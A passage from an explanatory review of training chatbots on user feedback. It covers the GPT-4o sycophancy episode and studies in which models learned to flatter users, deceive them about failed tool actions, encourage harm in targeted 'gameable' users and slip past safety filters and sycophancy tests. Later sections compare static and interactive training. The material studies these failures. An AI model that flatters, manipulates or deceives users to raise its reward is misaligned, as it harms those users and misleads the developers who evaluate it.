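OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy,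 because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

The company called this an early assessment and did not report the effect of each change separately, so the episode doesn't prove that thumbs ratings alone made the model sycophantic. Memory also made the problem worse in some cases.

Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on stored prompts, showed no cause for concern, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results and later called this the wrong decision.

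The A/B tests could not provide an independent check on the new reward. They measured thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and how much people used the model, all of which may improve when a model flatters people. If a test shares the reward's bias, a good result shows only that training raised the reward.

After two days of monitoring, OpenAI had concluded by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

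### Training on users who can be influenced

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested a more extreme version of this problem before the GPT-4o update. In each round, they collected conversations between simulated users and the current version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, labelled the best-rated ones thumbs up and the worst-rated ones thumbs down, and trained the model on them using KTO. KTO resembles DPO but learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. Other language models wrote the users' ratings and any follow-up messages.

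| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Supporting a harmful desire | To encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Travel booking, with a booking tool that failed | Hiding the failure | To claim success or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user making the harmful choice and enjoying it | To leave out the dangers |
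| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly with extreme views |

The model had already had safety training and behaved well in most of these settings at first, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned to behave harmfully.

In these experiments, every user rewarded the harmful behaviour. For the therapy-style chats, Williams and colleagues then made only some users "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A low percentage offers little protection because the model can encourage drug use among gameable users without losing reward from the other 98%.

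The model wrote only one reply in each therapy-style chat, so this targeting required information about the person rating it but not a long conversation. Williams and colleagues point out that annotators are harder to target because the model usually has no information about who will judge it. It can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. An annotator who chats with the model before judging it loses some of this protection, because the chat can reveal information about them.

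Williams and colleagues tried adding ordinary safety data, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. They also used GPT-4o mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped more, but it backfired in the booking task. The model stopped lying about bookings and instead discouraged travel, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York, which the filter had trouble detecting as harmful.

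Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the manipulative behaviour. When 2% of users could be manipulated into giving positive feedback, the trained model scored about the same as the original model. Adding safety data to the training improved scores on these tests without fixing the behaviour, so a developer could wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

The experiment shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how common they are. Williams and colleagues did not test real people. They designed the users' reactions to reward harmful behavior, and they acknowledge that the users in the risky-choice setting were unrealistic. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was also too unstable to produce much more harm than training on one or two turns.

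### When the model cannot tell who wants flattery

A model can target people only if it has clues about what they want. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model has few such clues. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to comfort simulated users, using each user's emotional state at the end of the conversation as the reward. They varied the share of users who secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, from 0% to 50%, and kept the rest of the training the same.

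They then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who is at fault. The original model told 34% of the people at fault that they were not in the wrong. Training without validation-seekers left this rate almost unchanged. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised it by 3 to 4 points.

The model had become more likely to reassure everyone, whether or not they were at fault, so it had not lost its ability to distinguish the two groups. Among people at fault, reassurance rose by 11 points when they asked the model to say if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they made no request.

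When the model could see each user's goal during training, it reassured at least 96% of validation-seekers, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other users. This was closer to what Williams and colleagues found. When goals were hidden, the training environment's standard mix of users, 24.6% of them validation-seekers, was enough to produce the general shift. Scores on standard sycophancy tests again changed little.

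Using a separate model to rate conversations without access to users' goals may not stop training from teaching a model to please users. Zhang and colleagues replaced the emotional reward with another model's rating of the whole conversation. The rating model was not given users' goals, and its instructions did not mention agreement. Training with half the users seeking validation still produced 13 points more reassurance than training with none. With the original reward, the difference was 17 points. The rated conversations included users' reactions, so the ratings may have indirectly rewarded pleasing them.

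All the users were simulated, and the main experiments used only one family of models. But the study found that the mix of simulated users, a choice developers can easily overlook, affects how readily a model agrees with everyone, even if the reward formula stays the same.

### Do real users expose the fault?

Cursor argues that real users make cheating harder to hide, and describes each attempt by the model to exploit its reward as, in effect, a bug report. The company adds that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. But the dispute is about whether users' reactions capture what they want.

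The argument works best for faults that users notice quickly and dislike, such as code that doesn't run. It is weaker when users notice too late. For example, a traveller may rate a false booking confirmation highly and learn only at the airport that it was false. The argument fails when users like the fault, because someone who enjoys flattery has no reason to complain about it. The GPT-4o episode supports both sides, since wider use helped OpenAI discover the problem within days, but users in the A/B test had rated the update favourably.

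Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations between real users and Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs, replace their own value judgments or lead them to act against their values. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common of the three severe problems. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

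The team also found rare cases of actual harm. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted for their personal relationships. But most users who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed, such as conspiracy theories, still held those beliefs, so they would not report a problem. The study mainly measured the potential for harm, and people who rate conversations may differ from other users. It also did not train a model on the ratings, so although it shows that the ratings could reward harmful replies, it does not show how much training on them would worsen the problem.

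### Fixed preference data also rewards agreement

Models learned to please users before companies trained them on users' live reactions. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly said it had made a mistake 98% of the time.

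"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" looked for a cause of sycophancy in 15,000 stored comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled each pair of responses for 23 features, such as truthfulness and friendliness, and a statistical model predicted the annotators' choices from these labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response annotators chose. They also favoured truthful responses, and no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

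The team then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that confirmed the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the correction usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers who did not necessarily hold the false belief, and could not look up the facts, also chose sycophantic replies more often for harder misconceptions. Raters other than the user can therefore reward agreement with the user simply because it is convincing.

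Later studies suggest that stored preferences are only part of the cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. For OLMo 3, one of the largest later rises came after preference tuning, when agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. These models learned from stored preferences, so the results do not show how training on live reactions would have affected them.

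The preference for agreeable responses also depends on who is judging. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared how often the winning response was more agreeable than the loser with how often it was less agreeable. Overall, the first share was larger by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which uses annotators from five countries. Much of this agreement was appropriate because the user was right.

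The datasets differed more when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. The preference for the more agreeable response was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's data, while Community Alignment annotators preferred the less agreeable response by 2.3 points. This fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people reward agreement more when they judge answers to their own prompts, because they may share the mistake in the prompt. But the datasets also contain different requests and responses, so the comparison cannot confirm the conjecture.

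Training on fixed preference data can therefore also make a model sycophantic. Learning from users' reactions adds other risks, because the model can adapt to the person who rates it and influence that person before they give the rating.

### When training changes what people want

So far, the tenant has wanted the same thing throughout, even if flattery distorted the rating. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider what a developer should maximise if the model can change what the person wants. Let θ_t be the person's state of mind at turn t, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. A system that collects a reaction at every turn maximises roughly

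E[ R(s₁, y₁; θ₁) + … + R(s_H, y_H; θ_H) ]

The model's replies affect the user's preferences (θ) as well as the conversation. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first one earns a reward of −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that earns +100. Over three turns the total is +100, and the policy with the highest total reward is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he would have objected at the start.

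Using only Bob's original preferences would avoid this but create other problems. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when training begins, the system will keep him from changing his mind. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

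Judging everything by the person's final preferences gives the system an even stronger incentive to change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues see a similarity to ordinary RLHF, in which people judge a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

Optimizing over more turns doesn't settle the matter either. It gives a system more ways to influence someone and more time to benefit from it, but a system that optimizes over fewer turns may miss the later costs. For example, clickbait attracts attention now but reduces trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the next click will choose it.

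Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or can be too cautious. Under the most cautious one, the system may act only if the person would consider the result at least as good as inaction, whatever preferences they might come to have, so in Bob's case it would do nothing.

Preventing all influence would also rule out much of what people want from an assistant. A good tutor, for example, raises a student's standards, and the student may then rate the same explanation lower. Educating someone and indoctrinating them can be mathematically identical, so developers have to decide which changes are legitimate and cannot determine this from users' ratings alone.

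### Remedies

One remedy is to add a separate reward for honesty or safety. This works only if that reward keeps enough weight relative to the other rewards, as the GPT-4o update showed. When Meta trained a chatbot to earn heart reactions, its safety scores fell despite a separate safety reward.

Shapira and colleagues propose a more precise correction, which penalizes any reply that agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing agreement. In the earlier example, this penalty is 0.5, equal to the advantage that agreeing replies had. They prove that the correction changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. The correction also requires a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and a model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tried other penalties, which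 reduced unwarranted reassurance in some training runs and failed or backfired in others.

Developers can also change who or what judges the replies. In the 2023 study of sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the conversations that Claude 2's reward model scored. Selecting replies with the altered scores produced less sycophancy. But replacing people with a model can also introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with scoring instructions that emphasised values chosen because they seemed likely to reward agreement, such as empathy and social harmony. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than with instructions that played down those values.

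Zhang and colleagues suggest adding simulated users who reward the model for challenging them. This would be easy in a simulation. With live users, a developer can only give more weight to some people's reactions, which requires knowing who wants honest criticism.

Measuring satisfaction over a longer period can reveal harms that an immediate rating misses, such as lost trust. But it may not reveal a false belief that the user still holds, and a user who has become dependent on an assistant may keep rating it highly.

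Delayed judgment has stronger experimental support when the outcome reveals a fact. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, training on ratings from judges who had already seen the outcome produced a much more useful assistant. The same approach should expose a false booking confirmation. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulated outcome may not capture long chains of cause and effect. Delay also can't undo a change in preferences, because by the time Bob looks back, the system has already changed his.

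If a company doesn't trust certain reactions, it can also use them only to help select examples for fine-tuning, as Nie and colleagues did with predicted thumbs-up ratings. This limits how strongly training optimizes the model for those reactions, though the selected examples may still reflect some of their bias.

Finally, developers can test for sycophancy separately from user satisfaction before they release a model. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI added such tests and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing how models respond to users who are at fault separately from how they respond to users who are not, and including explicit requests for honesty in the tests. For targeted manipulation, Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting suspicious conversations from training, because a general test may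 not include the kind of user the model has learned to exploit.

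## Which kind of training has produced the better assistant?

So far, static-context training has produced better assistants than interactive training with simple role-play users. Interactive training does as well or slightly better when the simulated user resembles the users in the test. This evidence comes from a handful of experiments on small models. Two recent experiments tested their assistants with people, but neither included a model from static-context training in those tests.

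### Changing only the simulated user

The most careful comparison is *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, by Suh and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley. They started from one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and trained a separate copy against each of four simulated users. All four simulators used the same 14-billion-parameter model:

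- a role-play simulator that wrote every user message from a summary of the user's goal;
- a role-play simulator that began with a real user's first message from WildChat;
- a role-play simulator that also began with a real message but then acted out a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user or a careless typist;
- a fine-tuned simulator, trained on about 269,000 WildChat conversations, that began with a real message too.

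Everything else stayed the same. Two judge models scored each finished conversation from 0 to 10 for how well it served the user's goal, and GRPO trained the assistant on the average score. Conversations lasted at most five turns, and one training run used about 100,000 conversations.

The 283 people in the human study wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each tried two of three assistants and picked the better reply at every turn. At least 90 people compared each pair.

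| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the simplest role-play user vs untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator vs untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator vs trained with the simplest role-play user | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Training with a role-play user raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when the same role-play user tested it. The gain was smaller when the fine-tuned simulator played the user, from 60.9 to 72.9, and people noticed no clear improvement.

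The result is weaker evidence against role-play than it seems. People tested only the simplest of the three role-play versions, which was also the weakest in automatic tests, and the confidence interval includes a gain of a few points.

The study's design may also have hidden some benefits of interactive training. After each choice, the conversation continued from the preferred reply. If one assistant asked a useful question and the participant chose that reply, the other assistant would also receive the answer. The win rates therefore measure which replies people preferred during a live conversation, not which assistant, on its own, would have led them to a better piece of writing.

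The weak role-play result is more puzzling because Suh and colleagues took their role-play instructions from CollabLLM, whose assistant did satisfy real writers better than the untrained model. CollabLLM used a larger starting model, a different simulator and a reference-based reward, any of which could explain the conflicting results.

### Static-context training in the same experiment

An appendix to the Berkeley paper has the closest test of static against interactive training. Suh and colleagues cut real WildChat conversations after each user message and had the same 3-billion-parameter model write the next reply. The same two judges scored that reply on the same criteria, and the researchers trained the model with GRPO as before.

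The comparison used WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult conversations kept out of training. Each assistant writes one reply to each stored conversation. Three other judge models then check the reply against a list of requirements, about 11 per conversation.

| Training | Requirements satisfied | Static model's win rate against this assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 67.9% |
| Simplest role-play user | 53.6% | 63.0% |
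| Role-play user, real first message | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| Role-play user, real first message and personas | 57.7% | 57.9% |
| Static context | 61.0% | – |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 49.3% |

The static model beat every assistant trained with a role-play user. It tied with the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, scoring 49.3% with a margin of error of 2.8 points.

WildBench suits static-context training, as the team points out. The model reads a stored conversation containing another assistant's replies and writes a single response, which is exactly what the static model practised. The benchmark also cannot give credit for a clarifying question based on how the user answers it. A tie is a good result for interactive training under these conditions.

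The team also had the assistants talk with simulated users about thousands of held-out goals. The four simulators from training played the users, as did a fifth that was fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations with different assistants. The assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulator beat the static model with all five, by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. The best of the assistants trained with role-play stayed within about one point of the static model with the first four simulators, but fell 4.1 points behind with the fifth.

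This second test favours interactive training because it scores whole conversations with the same judges that supplied the training reward, and interactive training maximised that score. Each test suits a different method and the differences are small in both, so neither settles which method is better.

The size of the simulator may matter more. When Suh and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter simulator in the same way, the assistant trained against it satisfied 64.8% of WildBench requirements, compared with 61.0% for the static model. They did not compare the two assistants directly, but they scored both on WildBench, which suits static training. When they built the persona-based role-play user from a newer 32-billion-parameter model, the assistant trained against it reached only 59.2%. A larger fine-tuned simulator also predicts real users' messages more accurately.

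Each of these assistants appears to come from a single training run, so the confidence intervals cover the choice of test conversations but not variation between training runs. Repeating the main experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant gave the same order, from 36.1% of requirements with the simplest role-play user to 42.9% with the fine-tuned simulator. The team did not report a static version at that size.

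Naous and colleagues found a much smaller penalty for training with a role-play user when they tested their simulators that rate the assistant. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on conversations that began with real messages, and tested it on WildBench. With an outside judge supplying the reward, the share of requirements the assistant satisfied rose from 28.8% to 39.8% after training with a role-play user and to 40.6% after training with a fine-tuned simulator. The best version, trained with a simulator that also supplied the reward, reached 41.4%.

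The gap between role-play and fine-tuned simulators was 5.1 points in the Berkeley experiment but 0.8 in the one by Naous and colleagues, who used smaller simulators, with 4 billion parameters, and scored every turn instead of the whole conversation. Simulator size probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because at Berkeley a 7-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator worked almost as well as the 14-billion-parameter one. Scoring each turn may give the assistant more precise feedback on which replies were good, and so make it less dependent on how the simulated user behaves, though neither team tested this.

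### Mathematics and document editing

Wang and colleagues at Fudan University, who derived the bounds on distribution shift, compared static and interactive training directly. They trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on two tasks from CollabLLM: helping a simulated student with a hard mathematics problem and helping a simulated user write a document. The document task was scored with BLEU, which measures how much wording a text shares with a reference. Conversations lasted up to seven rounds, and the final score was the reward.

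The interactive training used two simulators. One was an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model prompted to act as the user. The other was the same model after further training on examples of how the user should behave ("calibration").

| Training | Correct mathematics answers | Similarity to target document (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 32.2 |
| Offline DPO, following CollabLLM | 82.3% | 33.1 |
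| Static context | 85.0% | 33.8 |
| Interactive, uncalibrated simulator | 89.3% | 26.1 |
| Interactive, calibrated simulator | 91.5% | 34.6 |

In mathematics, interactive training did better than static training by 4.3 points even with the uncalibrated simulator. But the test had only 200 problems, so that lead is about nine problems, and the uncalibrated version's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.4 points across three runs. The calibrated version's lead of 6.5 points is more convincing.

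In document editing, training with the uncalibrated simulator left the assistant worse than it was before any training and made its conversations about 60% longer. Training with the calibrated simulator eliminated this decline and scored 0.8 higher than static training, but that difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Averaged over both tasks, interactive training with the uncalibrated simulator scored 57.7 and static training 59.4, which contradicts the paper's statement that interactive training consistently performs better.

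Wang and colleagues blame the simulator, which accepted bad work too readily and sometimes gave away parts of the reference answer. An assistant trained with it might do badly with a user who revealed less. That would explain the document scores, though the experiment does not isolate the cause.

The larger problem is that the calibrated simulator had learned to imitate the test user. The paper describes calibration as training on real human conversations, but according to its appendix, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the user's side of all of them. The same model played every user in the final test and judged the mathematics answers. Wang and colleagues call the evaluation independent of the training simulator, but this is true only of the uncalibrated simulator.

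The conversations used for static training also came from Qwen3-235B. Both the static model and the calibrated interactive model were therefore trained with something close to the test user, so comparing them is fairer than comparing either with the uncalibrated version. The experiment supports training against users who resemble the ones the assistant will meet, but it provides no evidence about human users.

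The mathematics score measures whether the assistant's final answer was right, not whether the student learned to solve the next problem. In one published example, the student states the full problem, the assistant solves it at once and the conversation ends. The team found 29 problems that the untrained model got wrong and the calibrated version got right. In 62% of them, the main change was that the assistant solved the problem more directly.

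### Learning what to ask

If interactive training has a special advantage, it should show up in clarifying questions, because a question's value depends on the user's answer. In *IntentRL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to question users before a "deep research" agent starts work. Such agents may spend half an hour searching the web and writing a report, so misunderstanding the request can waste that time.

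Training had two stages. The first, static-context training on 2,347 turns of synthetic dialogue, rewarded questions for resembling a hidden requirement that made sense to ask about at that point. In the second, the team had the resulting model talk with a simulated user, added those conversations to the stored ones, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the mixture. This stage also penalised repeated and irrelevant questions.

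| Training | Score on stored dialogues | Questions that matched a hidden requirement | Hidden requirements covered | Quality of the final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored dialogues only | 2.43 | 22.9% | 20.3% | 42.9 |
| Both stages | 2.43 | 36.4% | 27.5% | 43.7 |
| Both stages, no penalties | 2.43 | 12.7% | 15.8% | 42.0 |
| Second stage without the first | 1.65 | 16.2% | 16.0% | 39.8 |

(The paper is inconsistent about which of the two middle measures is which, but both move in the same direction.)

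The first three versions scored identically on a test that used stored dialogues. They differed only when they had to continue a conversation they had started themselves. The model trained only on stored dialogues tended to repeat questions and ignore what the user had just told it. WildBench also tests models on stored dialogues, so its near-tie between static and interactive training could hide a real difference in conversation.

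The simulated conversations helped only when combined with the penalties. Without the penalties, the model asked fewer useful questions than the version trained on stored dialogues alone. The second stage is only partly interactive, because it collects conversations from an earlier model and then trains on one question at a time. It resembles static-context training on more recent histories, an approach that also worked for Meta's chat characters.

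The first stage, training on stored dialogues, also brought most of the practical benefit. Reports scored 39.4 when the research agent received no clarification, so this stage accounts for about 82% of the total improvement. Luo and colleagues used the same kind of simulated user for training and testing, which probably overstates the benefit of the second stage.

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, used fully interactive training and then tested the result with people. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between 1 and 15 details, and rewrote the rest as a short request for an image. An 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, asked a simulated user questions and then wrote a full description for an image generator. Its reward was the share of missing details that it recovered:

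reward = missing details present in the final description / details removed

The simulated user was a model that could see the complete description and was prompted to answer only what the assistant asked. With this user, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the missing details and the trained model recovered 78.2%, asking the same number of questions. When neither could ask questions, the untrained model recovered 14.8% and the trained model 13.6%, so training had improved the model's questions rather than its ability to guess.

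In a preregistered study, 76 people each tried to recreate six pictures by writing a request and answering questions for as long as they liked. Their images matched the originals significantly better with the trained model than with the untrained one. They also answered significantly fewer questions and spent less time with the trained model.

A prompted user simulator can therefore train an assistant that helps people, despite the disappointing result at Berkeley. This one probably worked in part because its task was easy. It only had to look up facts in a description, and sounding like a person hardly mattered. Its politeness also could not raise the reward, which counted recovered details. But this kind of reward isn't sufficient, since Wang and colleagues used one for document editing and their uncalibrated simulator still did harm. The simulator must also withhold the answer until the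 assistant asks for it.

The image experiment was less successful at teaching the model when to stop. When the trained models could decide how many questions to ask, they usually asked too few and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details. M R and colleagues also trained a version with impatient users who might stop answering at any moment, hoping it would learn to ask the most important questions early. When both versions were tested with impatient users, this one recovered 65.9% of the details, less than the 69.1% recovered by the version trained with patient users. Simulated interaction does not automatically solve the problem of timing, which also appeared in Zhang, Knox and Choi's models. Those models were trained on stored labels and learned what to ask better than when to ask.

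### Which tasks benefit from a realistic user?

The choice of simulator matters most in open-ended work. Suh and colleagues trained one assistant with the fine-tuned simulator and another with the simplest role-play user. On WildBench, the first satisfied more requirements, by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing, 11.8 in role-playing and 10.2 in editing. The differences in mathematics and programming were not statistically significant. The team argues this is because success on those tasks depends mostly on whether the model can solve the problem, while good writing depends on adapting to what a particular user wants.

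Interaction can still help in mathematics. The Fudan assistants improved at it even with a poor simulator, perhaps because each conversation gave them a chance to find and correct a mistake, and the reward depended on whether the answer was correct. Interaction may help less when the feedback does not depend on what the model wrote, since Mu and colleagues found almost no benefit with a user who sent the same message after every failure.

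There is less evidence on conversation length. Suh and colleagues compared the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator with one trained with a role-play user that began with a real message. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the gap widened with each turn because the simulator's follow-ups became harder and the second assistant handled them less well. When the role-play user was used instead, the gap stayed roughly constant. With real people, the first assistant's lead also tended to grow during the conversation, though the estimates for single turns are imprecise.

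Both assistants in that comparison learned interactively, so the comparison shows how the effect of an unrealistic simulator builds up, but not whether static training falls further behind in long conversations. The argument about policy-induced distribution shift suggests that it would, but the Berkeley conversations ended after five turns and so provide little evidence either way.

Some kinds of realism in a simulator also seem to matter more than others. Suh and colleagues compared simulated messages with real ones on nine measures. Simulators that matched people in the meaning and length of their messages, and in when they ended the conversation, generally produced better assistants. Matching people's average word length or use of capital letters had no clear connection with the quality of the assistant. Role-play users almost never ended a conversation, so training with them rarely exposes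 an assistant to users leaving, as real users might. The comparison included few simulators, so these patterns are suggestive at best.

### Model size, judges and cost

The assistants in these experiments had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading assistants in 2026. A stronger model may already ask sensible questions and keep track of a long conversation, which would leave less for interactive training to improve. A stronger model may also be better at exploiting a simulator's weaknesses. These experiments do not show which effect would be larger.

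Language models also supplied much of the reward and most of the test scores. The Berkeley team used different judges for training and for WildBench, which reduces the risk that an assistant succeeds by matching one judge's biases. But several language models can share a bias, such as one toward longer or more elaborate answers. Some participants in the Berkeley study complained that the winning assistant's answers were too long or too literary when they wanted brief ones.

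None of these comparisons gives static and interactive training the same amount of computation. A Berkeley run with a simulated user took about three days on eight processors (roughly 600 processor-hours), but the paper gives no figure for the static run. A five-turn conversation requires five replies and several simulated messages to produce one score, while static-context training produces a score for every reply. With the same computation, a developer using static training might have trained the model on many more conversations or trained a larger model.

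Of the eight processors at Berkeley, two ran the simulated user and four ran the judges, which static training also needs. Naous and colleagues used the simulator's own ratings, so they didn't need to run a separate judge. The extra computation required for interactive training therefore depends heavily on how the developer obtains the reward.

Suh and colleagues suggest a compromise between the two methods, in which training would start from a real stored conversation, cut at any point, and simulate only the next few turns. The assistant would then practise on histories that real users helped to write, as in static-context training, but the score would also reflect how a user might respond to its reply. Each episode would take less compute, and the simulator's errors would have fewer turns to build up. But, as with CollabLLM's short look-ahead, questions that help only later in the conversation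 would get too little credit.
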